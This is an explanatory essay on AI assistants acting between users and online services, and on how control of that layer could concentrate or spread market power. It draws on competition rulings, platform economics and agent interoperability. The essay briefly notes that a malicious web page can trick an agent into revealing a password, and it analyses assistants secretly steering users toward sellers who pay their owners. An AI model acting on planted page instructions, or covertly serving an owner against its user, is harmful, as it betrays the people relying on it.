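# AI assistants between users and software: how control of the interface can concentrate or spread power

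## What does an AI assistant do between a person and their software?

An AI assistant, which many companies and researchers call an "AI agent", takes requests in ordinary language and carries them out in other software. If someone types "book me a table for four on Friday", the assistant opens the booking site, finds a time and fills in the form. The assistant is part of the interface layer, the software through which a person reaches other software. That layer used to be a desktop, then a web browser or a phone's home screen, and people opened, compared and clicked things themselves.

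People use "chatbot", "assistant" and "agent" loosely. *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services* (Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems by how much they can do. A chatbot replies only from what its model learned in training, as the first public ChatGPT did in 2022. An answer engine also searches the live web and writes a direct answer. A task-executing agent can do all this and also act on other companies' services by booking, buying and submitting forms. Who controls the interface matters most for task-executing agents, but they are new, and most of the evidence so far concerns chatbots and answer engines.

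### One request, from speech to dinner

Suppose someone says to their phone: "Order my usual dinner and tell Sam when it arrives."

A request first has to reach an assistant, through a wake phrase, a button, a separate app or a chat window. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, takes messages in its own app or in WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Wake phrases and buttons depend on whoever makes the phone and its operating system. Samsung, for instance, lets its customers call up the assistant of Perplexity, a smaller AI company, by saying "Hey Plex". A person who talks to a new phone has usually accepted the default assistant, and may never have thought about which one to use.

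Next the assistant gathers context, because it can't interpret "my usual" without records. It needs past orders and a home address, and it needs the contact list to work out which Sam the user means. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, pointed out in its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) that agents of this kind need access to a user's messages, calendar, documents and apps to do their work. The user does not normally see which records the assistant opened or lacked. If someone orders through an app on weekdays and phones the restaurant on Sundays, the app's records will be missing the Sunday orders.

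The underlying model then turns the sentence into a plan: find the order, check that the restaurant is open, place the order, watch the delivery status, and write to Sam. This involves small decisions. "Usual" could mean the most frequent order or the latest one. If the noodle place is closed, the assistant could stop and ask, or pick something similar. Rondina and colleagues stress that the process is probabilistic, so the same sentence may not produce the same plan twice. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes how Muse draws up its own plan and goes ahead once the user authorizes it, while a separate agent, Sentinel, checks for actions the user has not approved. Authorizing a plan gives the user less control if they can see only part of it.

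Now the assistant has to pick a service. The same restaurant may be on DoorDash, on Uber Eats and on its own website, at three different prices. A person who opens an app by hand makes this choice themselves and can see the rival's icon on the screen. An assistant chooses by following a rule in software that belongs to someone else. This allows for *self-preferencing*, in which a firm favours its own products over those of rivals when it chooses for users or presents choices to them. A supermarket does this when it puts its own-brand cereal at eye level. An assistant whose owner also ran a delivery business could do it by always ordering there, without showing the customer the other options.

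Some assistants don't choose between delivery services because one of those services runs them. DoorDash, for example, lets US customers text an agent in Apple's Messages app. The agent searches local restaurants, scans menus and builds a cart, according to The News International's *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent* (2026). It probably wouldn't suggest ordering through a competitor such as Uber Eats.

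An assistant that acts for the user fills the cart, accepts the delivery fee, sets a tip and pays. The user no longer sees the menu, the special offers, the waiting times at other restaurants or the pre-ticked box. Many products leave the last click to the user. As of July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence knew of no company that could complete a purchase without the shopper's involvement; the agents it looked at sent people to the merchant's site to confirm and pay. Some US services have since taken complete orders from agents, though very few.

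Last, the assistant reports back. Once the delivery service marks the order as delivered, the assistant messages Sam, very likely in yet another company's app, and tells the user that dinner is here. Its report to the user is a sentence or two long, and will probably give the price but leave out the restaurants the assistant passed over. If the kitchen swapped a dish, the user may not find out until they open the bag.

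### API calls and screen automation

An assistant can act in another company's software in two quite different ways, and they ask different things of that company.

An *API* (application programming interface) is a documented way for one program to call another without using its screen. For the dinner order, the assistant would send the delivery service a short structured message containing the restaurant, the dishes, the address and a payment authorization, and would get back a price and an order number. This is quick and leaves little room for misreading. But the delivery service must build the API, keep it running, and give the assistant access, typically by issuing a key (a password for software) on terms the service sets. Companies that answered the French consultation complained about this control. One wrote that established platforms restrict or degrade API functions, cap the number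 of requests, or withhold capabilities that their own assistants have. These companies have an interest in the matter, and the Autorité de la concurrence relayed their complaints without ruling on them. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic, gives such connections a common form, but each service must still agree to the connection.

*Screen automation* means operating an app or website by reading its screen and imitating taps, clicks and typing. The assistant looks at the page, finds the "Reorder" button, clicks it, checks what changed and carries on. Muse works partly this way; according to Meta, it can open a browser and fill out forms. The delivery service doesn't have to build or sign anything beforehand, but it does have to allow the assistant in, because it can detect and block automated visitors or sue their makers, as Amazon sued Perplexity over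 its Comet browser. On a phone, the operating system must also allow one app to see and control another, so the company that owns the operating system can block the assistant even when the delivery service has no objection.

Screen automation is also clumsier. When a redesign moves a button, the assistant has to find it again, and web pages present much of their information in forms suited to human eyes. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that fewer than 1% of web pages in France would let an agent recommend a product reliably. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from the company Mirakl, which published it while launching a product to fix the problem.

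Both methods provide some *interoperability*, the ability of products from different firms to work together. Email is interoperable, so a person with a Gmail address can write to someone on Outlook. For assistants, full interoperability would mean that any assistant worked with any phone, app or website. APIs provide interoperability where the companies agree to it, while screen automation provides a rougher version without their agreement, as long as nobody blocks it.

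### Who holds which layer

A person who orders dinner through an assistant relies on several layers of software, each of which determines part of the outcome. The device and its operating system are closest to the user, and the apps and websites that offer the food, rooms and taxis are farthest away. The assistant relies on a model, the trained system that does the reading and planning. The company that sells the assistant does not have to own the model. Perplexity's assistant can run on Anthropic's Claude models, and Amazon's Alexa+ uses a mixture of Amazon's models and other companies'.

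| Layer | What it settles in the dinner order | Some of the firms that hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Device and operating system | Which assistant answers, and what it may read and control | Apple (iPhone), Google (Pixel, Android), Samsung (phones), Microsoft (Windows) |
| Browser | How the assistant can work on websites | Google (Chrome), Microsoft (Edge), Perplexity (Comet) |
| Assistant | What the request means, which service gets it, what the user hears afterwards | OpenAI (ChatGPT, Dots), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta (Muse, Meta AI), Microsoft (Copilot), Amazon (Alexa+) |
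| Underlying model | How well the assistant understands and plans | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral |
| Apps and websites | The food, the price, and whether outside assistants may order | DoorDash, Uber, Amazon (store), Google (Gmail, Maps), Meta (WhatsApp), Microsoft (Outlook, Teams) |

Google and Microsoft are in every row. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around those companies' assistants. Colville campaigns on this question and wrote a report for the Open Markets Institute on the danger of an agent monopoly, but the product lists are easy to check. OpenAI and Anthropic have strong models and popular assistants, but they reach many of their users through phones and operating systems that other companies own. The Autorité de la concurrence noted that both had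 nonetheless won an important place without controlling the whole chain, so owning the lower layers has not been decisive so far.

A firm that controls access between businesses and users is a *gatekeeper*. In a town where everybody orders dinner through one app, the app's owner is a gatekeeper for the restaurants, which must accept its commission or lose the customers. The term also has a legal meaning under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires large firms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers to meet fixed duties, such as letting rivals connect.

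A gatekeeper's strength depends a good deal on *multi-homing*, which is using several competing services side by side. A traveller with both Uber and Lyft can compare them, and so can a driver who works for both. Someone with only one of the apps is single-homing. The Autorité de la concurrence found that users of AI assistants often multi-home at present, both at home and at work. Asking two chatbots the same question takes a minute, but it is less clear that people will keep two assistants that each need access to their mail, calendar and bank card.

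### How far things have gone

Consumer products that act for people, rather than just talk with them, are only a few months old. According to Colville, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have each released a personal agent for the general public since mid-2026. Meta opened Muse to adults in the United States on September 8, and OpenAI released Dots the same month. These agents send emails, book travel, shop and fill out forms.

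A very large number of people use AI assistants of some kind. ChatGPT's mobile app passed one billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026), and Google reported more than 900 million monthly users for Gemini that month. The market is also concentrated. The French authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026.

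The authority took that percentage from Sensor Tower, a market-data firm that counted unique users across mobile apps and the web. Tech Digest gives the shares at the end of May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, which add up to 84.4%. These are shares of users, not of purchases or of tasks that an assistant carried out, and the authority uses "AI agent" broadly enough to include ordinary chat. Somebody who asked ChatGPT for a recipe counts as much as somebody who let it run their calendar. The count probably also misses many people who use an assistant inside another product, such as Meta AI in WhatsApp or Copilot in Word. Three companies have most of the market whether it is measured by users or by time spent, but they are not the same three. By time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026, Sensor Tower put ChatGPT, the Chinese assistant DeepSeek and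 Gemini on top, with nearly 90% between them. Claude, whose growth came largely on the web, was not in the top three.

Outside agents handle very few errands. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from Uber's call with analysts that they booked four Uber rides and 500 Uber Eats deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. Uber's total was 320 million rides and deliveries, so agents booked fewer than two in a million. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, spoke of "maybe several hundred orders in total" since the agents had started. DoorDash had 993 million orders in the third quarter, or almost eleven million a day, according to *DoorDash Q3 revenue rises 34% to $4.6B* (secwatch.observer, 2026). Airbnb described its agent bookings as immaterial.

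One reason for the low usage is that ordering was already easy. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride and 90 seconds to order food. Another reason is that people hesitate to trust an agent with their card number. These executives have a stake in the outcome, because all three companies are developing their own AI tools and would rather customers stayed inside their apps. They can also count only the agents they recognize, and an assistant using a customer's own browser may look just like the customer. Even if the true figure were a hundred times higher, it would still be negligible. The figures cover only the first weeks of products launched in September, so they cannot show how usage will change.

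Assistants have more influence before a purchase, when people are deciding what to buy. Even then, the Autorité de la concurrence estimated that agents directly send French shopping sites less than 5% of their traffic, and gave a projection of nearly 25% by 2030.

The providers want assistants to do much more than speed up a takeaway order. Two years before these launches, *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (Gabriel and Manzini, 2024), written for Google DeepMind, described a future in which millions of assistants book holidays, manage social lives and deal with one another on people's behalf. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 that everyone would have a capable personal agent that "will work 24/7 on your behalf", looking after everything from health and finances to relationships. Colville reads the companies' common aim as a single assistant through which people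 do nearly everything digital, from buying groceries to using government services. One company that answered the French consultation expected assistants to stop waiting for instructions. In its example, an agent notices that a pair of running shoes has done 800 kilometres, finds the new model on sale, and asks only whether to go ahead.

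## Why would control of the assistant give its owner power?

A *chokepoint* is a position that many transactions have to pass through, so that whoever holds it can set terms or refuse passage. A toll bridge is a chokepoint if the next bridge is fifty kilometres upstream. If there is a free one around the corner, it is just a bridge. The argument that an AI assistant could become a chokepoint between people and the businesses that serve them rests on five premises:

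1. People send most of their requests through one assistant.
2. The assistant chooses which service carries out a request.
3. People rarely check that choice.
4. The services cannot reach those people any other way.
5. Leaving the assistant is costly.

If all five premises are true, the assistant's owner can charge businesses for access to its users and send users wherever it earns most, and neither group can do much about it. But each is a matter of degree, and some can be false while the others are true.

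### What each premise supports

Suppose all the diners in a city order through one assistant. A restaurant that quarrels with the assistant's owner loses them all at once. If the diners also use a second assistant, the restaurant can still appear there and loses much less business. Using more than one assistant, known as multi-homing, is common today. This weakens the premise that buyers depend on a single assistant, but less than it seems to. Someone who plans trips with Gemini and buys groceries with ChatGPT is multi-homing, but a supermarket can still reach that person only through ChatGPT. Multi-homing protects a seller only if its buyers use more than one assistant for the thing it sells.

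The assistant's owner can sell the power to choose between services, but mostly loses that power when the user names the service. If someone asks for "two pizzas from Luigi's, through DoorDash", an assistant that ordered from anywhere else would look broken. This gives some protection to businesses that people ask for by name, but very little to a new restaurant with no reputation.

The less people check an assistant's choices, the further its owner can depart from their interests. A traveller who compares prices will notice that the assistant booked a €140 room when the same room cost €110 elsewhere, and will trust it less next time. Experiments on steering have begun to measure how often people notice. But even careful checking doesn't limit the owner's commission, because a hotel can pay a steep fee on a booking that was the best one for the guest, who will find nothing wrong.

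The size of that fee depends on whether the hotel has another way to reach the guest. A seller with walk-in customers, a mailing list and a good position in search results can turn the assistant's owner down. Nearly every seller can do this today, because assistants send shops so little of their traffic. This could change as people use assistants more, partly because shops would know less about their customers. When a purchase goes through an agent, the shop loses access to data about the customer's behaviour, according to *AI agents*, the Autorité de la concurrence's press release on its July 2026 opinion. A shop that doesn't know who looked at what will find it harder to win those people back with an email or a discount.

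How long the owner keeps this power depends on how hard it is for users to leave. Economists call this difficulty the switching cost, meaning the money, time, data or convenience a user loses by moving to a rival. If it is close to zero, an owner who treats users badly soon has fewer of them, and less to offer businesses. Colville writes that the risks are lower in a competitive market where people can easily change agents. This is right for users but only partly right for businesses, which must still reach customers through an assistant after those customers switch.

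### Where the argument comes from

The idea is much older than AI assistants. Around 2000, economists developed the theory of markets with two groups of customers, with credit cards and video games in mind. In 2015 the business writer Ben Thompson popularized a version for the internet called "aggregation theory". Online distribution costs almost nothing, so a company that attracts the users can get suppliers to come to it and accept its terms. Google, for example, became important to all websites without having to own any of them.

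In 2025 several groups of researchers applied this to assistants built on language models. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) warned that agents run by the existing platforms would tighten lock-in and entrench those companies, and proposed agents controlled by users instead. In *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argued that Google, Amazon and similar companies have a strong incentive to resist outside assistants, because whoever controls the user's main interface controls the information, the data and the ways of making money. In their account, the assistant adds a new gatekeeper on top of the old ones.

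*Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI* distinguishes two dangers. The "more immediate" danger is that companies that already control phones, search or shopping hold back other firms' assistants. This is *foreclosure*, shutting a competitor out of a market by denying it something it needs. The "more distant" danger, which the five premises describe, is that the assistants become gatekeepers themselves and steer demand. The two dangers would merge if an established gatekeeper's own assistant became the one everybody used.

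The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, expects something like that merger. It first published Sally Hubbard's *Who Do AI Agents Work For*, which argued that agents must either work for their users or make plain that they work for a corporation. Colville's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* followed in November 2026. It mainly adds an account of how one assistant could come to dominate by using its owner's other products, which a newcomer would lack, to reach people and learn about them.

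### Why sellers would pay

A console maker needs both gamers and game developers, and has to decide which of them to charge. Rochet and Tirole (2003) point out in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* that console makers sell the machine cheaply and collect royalties from developers. Similarly, card companies give cardholders favourable terms and charge shops, and free television charges advertisers instead of viewers.

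In their simplest model, a single platform charges buyers a fee *p*<sub>B</sub> and sellers a fee *p*<sub>S</sub> on each transaction, and handling a transaction costs it *c*. *D*<sub>B</sub> is the share of buyers willing to trade at their fee, and *D*<sub>S</sub> the share of sellers willing to trade at theirs. A sale needs one of each, so the platform's profit is

(*p*<sub>B</sub> + *p*<sub>S</sub> − *c*) × *D*<sub>B</sub> × *D*<sub>S</sub>.

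Because sales depend on the share of buyers multiplied by the share of sellers, a platform without buyers earns nothing from sellers, whatever it charges them. It can therefore make sense to charge buyers nothing, or even pay them, and recover the money from sellers. The best split of the fee is the one at which moving one cent from buyers to sellers would not change the number of sales.

The effect of competition between platforms depends on whether users multi-home, meaning they use more than one platform. In Rochet and Tirole's example, if most American Express customers also carry a Visa card, a shop can turn down the more expensive Amex and still take their payment by card. If they carry no other card, the shop has to accept Amex or risk losing them.

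When each buyer uses one platform and sellers use them all, economists call the result a *competitive bottleneck*. Armstrong and Wright, in *Two-sided Markets, Competitive Bottlenecks and Exclusive Contracts*, show that it can arise without anybody planning it if buyers prefer particular platforms and sellers regard them all as alike. The platforms then compete for buyers by subsidizing them. They don't compete for sellers, who will join every platform anyway, and the sellers keep none of the gains from trade.

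For example, a seller might earn €30 on each sale before paying any fee and have 400 buyers a month who reach it only through one assistant. If it refused the terms set by the assistant's owner, it would lose 400 × €30 = €12,000 a month. It would be better off accepting any fee below €30 a sale, so the owner could ask for nearly the whole €30.

Now suppose the seller could reach 300 of the 400 buyers another way, such as through a second assistant or a newsletter, at a cost of €5 each. If it refused, it would lose 100 sales, worth €3,000, and spend €1,500 on reaching the other 300 buyers. Refusing would therefore cost it €4,500, or €11.25 for each of the 400 sales, which is the most it will pay per sale.

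| Buyers the seller can reach another way | Cost of refusing | Highest fee per sale |
|---|---|---|
| None | €12,000 | €30.00 |
| 200 of 400 | €7,000 | €17.50 |
| 300 of 400 | €4,500 | €11.25 |
| All 400 | €2,000 | €5.00 |

In general, the highest fee the owner can charge is (1 − *s*)*m* + *sk*, where *m* is what the seller earns on a sale, *s* is the share of buyers it can reach elsewhere and *k* is the cost of reaching one of them there. Even in the last row the owner can charge €5, but that is an ordinary price for a useful service, since it is no more than the seller would spend to find the customer by other means.

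This formula does not include the number of assistants, so even if ten competed fiercely, each could still charge €30 for the buyers that only it can deliver. Germany's competition authority reasoned this way about platforms in 2016, in a passage that Belleflamme and Peitz quote. It expected a monopoly price on the side that uses several platforms and a fairly low price on the other, "despite potentially intensive platform competition". So a market with several good assistants and easy switching could be excellent for users but still hard on sellers. Sellers benefit when users keep two assistants at once or sometimes go to the shop's own website.

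Those fees are upper limits, and real ones would probably be lower. An assistant that can't order from popular shops is less useful, which gives those shops bargaining power. A flat fee of €25 would also drive away every seller that earns €20 a sale. A seller can still be better off paying several platforms than being stuck with one, since being on all of them lets it reach everybody.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that sellers will be the ones who pay. Rochet and Tirole list an exception, the makers of personal computer operating systems, who supported software developers and made their money from consumers. AI assistants have so far resembled operating systems more than credit cards, because their providers' revenue comes largely from subscriptions and usage fees. Phones are a less comforting precedent, since the companies that run the big app stores charge developers commissions.

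Sellers may also pass the fee on to customers. Card networks often forbade shops to charge more for card payments than for cash, and Rochet and Tirole note that British shops seldom charged more for cards even where they were allowed to. Cash customers can then end up paying part of the shop's cost of taking cards. Similarly, people who never use an assistant could help pay the fees for those who do if sellers charge the same price through every channel. If sellers add the fee only to orders from that assistant, its users will have a reason to buy direct, and the owner's power will shrink.

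### A list of links and a finished errand

A search engine also stands between people and businesses, and its owner sells prominence. Lin and colleagues cite Google's 2024 advertising revenue of $264 billion to show what control of users' attention is worth. Search is extremely profitable even though a page of links leaves the final choice to the user. Search can also do harm, and assistants are only partly new.

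But a results page still shows the hotel in fourth place. The user can recognize its name, compare its price with the others and scroll past the advertisements. When an assistant books a room, the second-choice hotel gets nothing, and the user doesn't find out that it was second. A research paper from the UK government calls this a shift "from using tools to delegating outcomes".

Rondina and colleagues compare assistants with earlier layers between people and online services: the domain name system, which turns web names into numerical addresses, then search engines, social media and "super apps", which put many services inside one app. They find that the assistant's position is new because its answers are probabilistic, so nobody can look up the rule behind a result, and because it can carry out actions itself. A chatbot that only recommends three hotels and links to them is still fairly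 close to a search page.

An advertisement can't persuade a person who doesn't look at the options. If the assistant completes the errand alone, a business can only pay to influence the assistant's decision. A human purchasing manager who took money from suppliers in exchange for choosing them would be taking kickbacks. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platform providers and advertisers whose aims a system may serve alongside the user's.

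Most products fall somewhere in between, since they show a few options or ask for confirmation before they pay. The Autorité de la concurrence lists the number of offers displayed as one of the things that let a developer steer demand. Asking for confirmation helps against some errors more than others. A screen that shows the hotel, dates and price lets the user catch a booking for the wrong weekend, but it won't reveal a cheaper room that the assistant left out.

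### What the owner could do to buyers and sellers

Colville expects a dominant agent company to charge merchants excessive commissions, favour partners and advertisers, and enable extreme surveillance pricing. The commissions are a direct result of the bottleneck, and the table above indicates how large they could get.

An assistant that favours whichever seller pays its owner most can steer users towards higher prices, because sellers that charge more can afford to bid more. For example, two shops might each buy the same headphones for €70. One sells them for €100 and earns €30, and the other sells them for €80 and earns €10. If the assistant's owner auctions the sale, the expensive shop can outbid the cheap one, and the user pays €20 extra. This works only as long as the user doesn't check other prices. An owner who wanted to keep users' trust would have to limit the practice or at least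 hide it well.

Surveillance pricing means setting each person's price using data about what that person would be willing to pay. An assistant that reads someone's email could know that they have to be at a funeral on Friday and will take almost any flight. Its owner could profit from this only by setting the fare itself or passing the information to the airline, and only if the traveller couldn't see other fares. The traveller could get around this with a second assistant or a quick look at the airline's website. Of the commercial harms Colville describes, this one seems to depend most on people having given up every other way to shop.

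Colville allows that such a company could behave fairly, but thinks commercial pressure would "almost certainly" push it towards harm. That is plausible for a firm that already has a monopoly or something near it. It doesn't tell us how likely the monopoly is. (Colville also expects political harms, which raise different questions.)

### Would the biggest assistant keep getting bigger?

Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that one or a few assistants could get far ahead of the rest because of *network effects*, which make a service more valuable to each user as others join, as with WhatsApp. They doubt that data, the usual explanation for what protects large AI companies, is decisive, because newcomers can buy or copy much of it, and more data helps less and less beyond a certain point. For assistants, they argue, the network effect would come from bargaining power.

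People who let an assistant shop for them also give its owner their power to shop elsewhere. One shopper has almost no bargaining power, but the owner of an assistant with millions of users can threaten to take them all to another retailer. The owner can then negotiate better prices, which attract more users, who add to its bargaining power. Network scientists call this pattern *preferential attachment*, in which newcomers tend to connect to whatever already has the most connections. The network ends up with a few enormous hubs, and smaller assistants fall behind even if their technology is just as good.

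The power can also add up across different goods. Agranat and Gal imagine an assistant that represents 25% of the buyers who matter to the retailer Target. That is well below the share that usually counts as a monopoly under competition law, but Target might accept the assistant's terms to avoid losing a large part of its sales. Or the assistant might represent 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, and use their combined purchases as leverage against a shop that sells all three.

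This is a theory, and Agranat and Gal give no measurements of its strength. One difficulty is that, in the simple bottleneck model, size alone doesn't get an assistant better terms. A seller who would pay €30 a sale to keep 400 buyers would also pay €30 a sale to keep 40. Refusing the smaller assistant costs the seller €1,200 instead of €12,000, but the cost per sale is the same. The loop can start only if a seller's loss from refusing an assistant grows faster than the number of buyers the assistant brings.

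It often would. Suppose the same seller earns €48,000 a month from 1,600 sales and spends €40,000 of that on rent and wages. If it loses the 40 buyers, its monthly profit falls from €8,000 to €6,800, and it can hold out for as long as it likes. If it loses the 400, it makes a monthly loss of €4,000 and will have to settle or shrink. So the loop is most convincing for sellers with high fixed costs and thin profits, and least convincing for a rich retailer that can withstand a long dispute.

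Handling many kinds of goods adds less to the assistant's power over a shop than it seems to. If the assistant sent its users elsewhere, a shop whose customers resembled the general market would lose between 10% and 20% of its sales of flashlights, tomatoes and mugs. That is more money than it would lose on flashlights alone, but not a larger share of its business. The assistant must also be able to get its users to switch shops. If 25% of Target's customers use it, but most of them want Target in particular or live next door to one, the threat of sending buyers elsewhere covers only the rest.

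If an assistant wins €10 off a purchase, its owner can either pass the €10 on to the user, which draws in more users, or keep it as profit. An owner would be wise to pass discounts on while the assistant is growing and keep them once rivals have gone. Agranat and Gal recognize this problem and say that the gains must go mainly to buyers, not to the agents. They also take seriously an earlier argument by Gal and Niva Elkin-Koren that pooled buying can be a useful counterweight to dominant sellers. While the assistant is growing, then, the loop would look beneficial, because everyone who joined would get lower prices.

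The present market offers little evidence about whether it will happen. The leading companies won their users while their agents were placing almost no orders, so pooled buying power cannot be the reason. The Autorité de la concurrence attributes the advantage of firms like Google to something more ordinary, their ability to build assistants into phones, browsers and other products that people already use. Using several assistants would also weaken the loop, because a shopper could ask two of them for a price and take the lower one.

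Once agents place orders in large numbers, researchers could test for Agranat and Gal's loop fairly directly. They could have a big assistant and a small one buy the same basket from the same shop on the same day, then compare what the two customers pay. If the big assistant's users regularly get a better price, and more people join it because of that, the loop is operating.

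## Could assistants spread power instead of concentrating it?

Many businesses that might come to depend on an assistant already depend on another company for their customers. A hotel pays Expedia a commission because travellers look for rooms there, and a small shop pays Amazon for much the same reason. If assistants could find the hotel and the shop without going through these platforms, both would have less reason to pay. The hopeful view is that assistants will weaken the platforms' control over access to customers.

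### Assistants that deal directly with businesses

In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) trace much of the platforms' power to the effort that communication takes. (All ten work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft sells an assistant but has no marketplace on the scale of Amazon's.) Their example is a woman who hesitates to change her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances again. Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable reduce this kind of effort by making everyone use one format. Sellers describe their goods in the platform's fields, buyers search with its tools, and the company that runs it ranks the results and takes a fee.

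Rothschild and colleagues imagine an alternative in which every customer has an *assistant agent* and every business has a *service agent* that answers on its behalf. A family's assistant could ask 200 hotels in Lisbon whether they have two adjoining rooms, a cot and someone at the desk at 2 a.m., and compare the replies in seconds. The hotels could answer without fitting their replies into Expedia's fields, and the parents wouldn't have to read 200 emails. Rothschild and colleagues argue that when communication takes so little effort, agents could in principle make platforms like Expedia unnecessary.

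Advertising would change too. Businesses pay for prominence because people have time to look at only a few offers. An assistant can look at thousands, but it would lack reliable information about which hotels are good. Rothschild and colleagues therefore expect businesses to compete for early customers who give useful feedback, perhaps by offering them lower prices.

All this requires communication to be *unscripted*, meaning that two agents can discuss anything without first agreeing on a format. Language models already make this largely possible. Communication also has to be *unrestricted*, so that any assistant may contact any business, and better models won't bring this about. In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses simple service agents for free, but only people on Meta's own platforms could reach them.

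Rothschild and colleagues use the term "agentic walled garden" for a closed arrangement in which a few firms give assistants away and limit which agents they can communicate with, much as app stores limit what people can install. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta already have enough users to do this, and OpenAI and Anthropic could build marketplaces of their own. The owner of such a marketplace could protect customers by keeping out fraudulent sellers, publishing ratings and insuring people against an agent's mistakes. But the owner could also take a large share of the profits, and someone might have one assistant for work and another for home that can't coordinate.

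In the open arrangement, a "web of agents", people and businesses own their agents and any agent can deal with any other, as any browser can open any website. This requires many companies and governments to agree on standards, and agents need ways to find one another, judge whom to trust and stay secure. A large company can build a walled garden by itself, which gives the closed arrangement a head start. Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, adds that walled gardens persist because they are less risky for the parties involved. Platforms can also keep switching costs high by restricting which agents may communicate, even when the technology would allow them all to do so.

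### Connecting services without their consent

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) argues that two abilities of language models let assistants open up closed platforms without waiting for anyone to agree.

First, AI models can help translate between data formats. Suppose one calendar app stores a meeting as a start time and a length, while another needs a start time, an end time and a time zone. A programmer can write a connector between them, but linking every pair among 20 such apps would take 190 connectors, and any app update can break one. A model can read the descriptions of both formats, work out how the fields correspond and write a short conversion program. The program can then run on its own, so the model doesn't have to process every meeting.

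This doesn't help if a company refuses to let the data out. For that case, Marro and Torr point to the second ability, imitating a human user through screen automation. Older automation scripts followed fixed instructions and failed when a page changed, but an agent built on a language model can adapt. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. If agents can do whatever a person can do on a screen, a company can't easily keep them out without making its site unusable for customers.

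Marro and Torr call the result "universal interoperability", meaning that any two digital services could exchange data and use each other's functions through an adapter that a model makes on demand. A charity could connect an old membership database to a new payment service without hiring developers. A firm could switch providers automatically when the first one failed, and people could use rival services side by side without losing their data or contacts. Marro and Torr expect this to lower switching costs and make it easier for newcomers to compete.

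The effect on a large social network would probably be smaller than they suggest, because screen automation threatens a company's control of the interface more than its control of the network. Someone who joins a rival network could have an assistant copy her photos and relay messages between her and friends who stayed behind. She would still need an account on the old network, which its owner could close. But she would no longer see the old network's feed or its advertisements, which is where the owner makes its money.

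Marro and Torr also admit many problems. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing a password. A model that converts medical records might drop the field for allergies, and the result could still look normal. People who only supervise a process become worse at stepping in when it fails. Unreviewed connectors pile up, and a single model update may break many of them. Website operators also resist automated access. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has a tool that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense.

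They concede that platforms have to recover their costs, and that agents should respect the same billing, usage limits and contracts as human developers. But a platform's owner can write a contract that bans outside agents or charges them a ruinous price. Agents will then have to stay out, or their makers will end up in court. This concession greatly weakens the claim that interoperability is "effectively unavoidable".

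Rothschild comes to nearly the opposite conclusion about screen automation. He notes that businesses are already restricting agents that imitate people, so he considers the method "unsustainable" as a basis for wide use and expects assistants to work through APIs and service agents instead. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), retailers disagree about how much to allow, and Amazon blocks outside agents. Boulos (2025), in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, calls such blocking a threat to liberty, which it could be only if the blocking sometimes works. Screen automation will probably give assistants access to millions of ordinary websites whose owners don't mind well before it gives them access to the few platforms with the most power and engineers.

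### Microsoft and the browser

A new layer of software has threatened a monopoly before. In the 1990s Windows had more than 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs. *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), a ruling by a US federal appeals court, explains that the large number of programs written for Windows protected that position. Windows gave developers thousands of ready-made functions through its APIs, such as one for drawing a box on the screen. Programs that used these functions were expensive to adapt to other systems. Users chose Windows because it had over 70,000 programs, and its large user base led developers to write more. IBM's rival system, OS/2, had about 2,500 programs at its peak.

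*Middleware* is software that offers developers APIs of its own. Two examples were Netscape's Navigator browser and Sun Microsystems' Java programming technology. Both ran on several operating systems, so a program that relied only on their APIs would run on any of those systems. If enough developers had written programs that way, customers could have left Windows without losing their software. Three-quarters of internet users had adopted Navigator within four months of its launch in December 1994, according to Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*.

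Microsoft acted against middleware long before it could replace Windows. Windows 98 had nearly ten thousand APIs, while Navigator and Java together had fewer than a thousand. Microsoft cut Navigator's distribution by restricting what PC makers could do with Windows, building its own browser into it and making deals with internet providers. It also gave developers Java tools that quietly produced programs for Windows alone. One internal document listed the goal "Kill cross-platform Java". When Intel continued to support Java, Bill Gates offered to withhold Microsoft's support from a technology made by Intel's competitor AMD if Intel would back off, and in 1997 Intel did.

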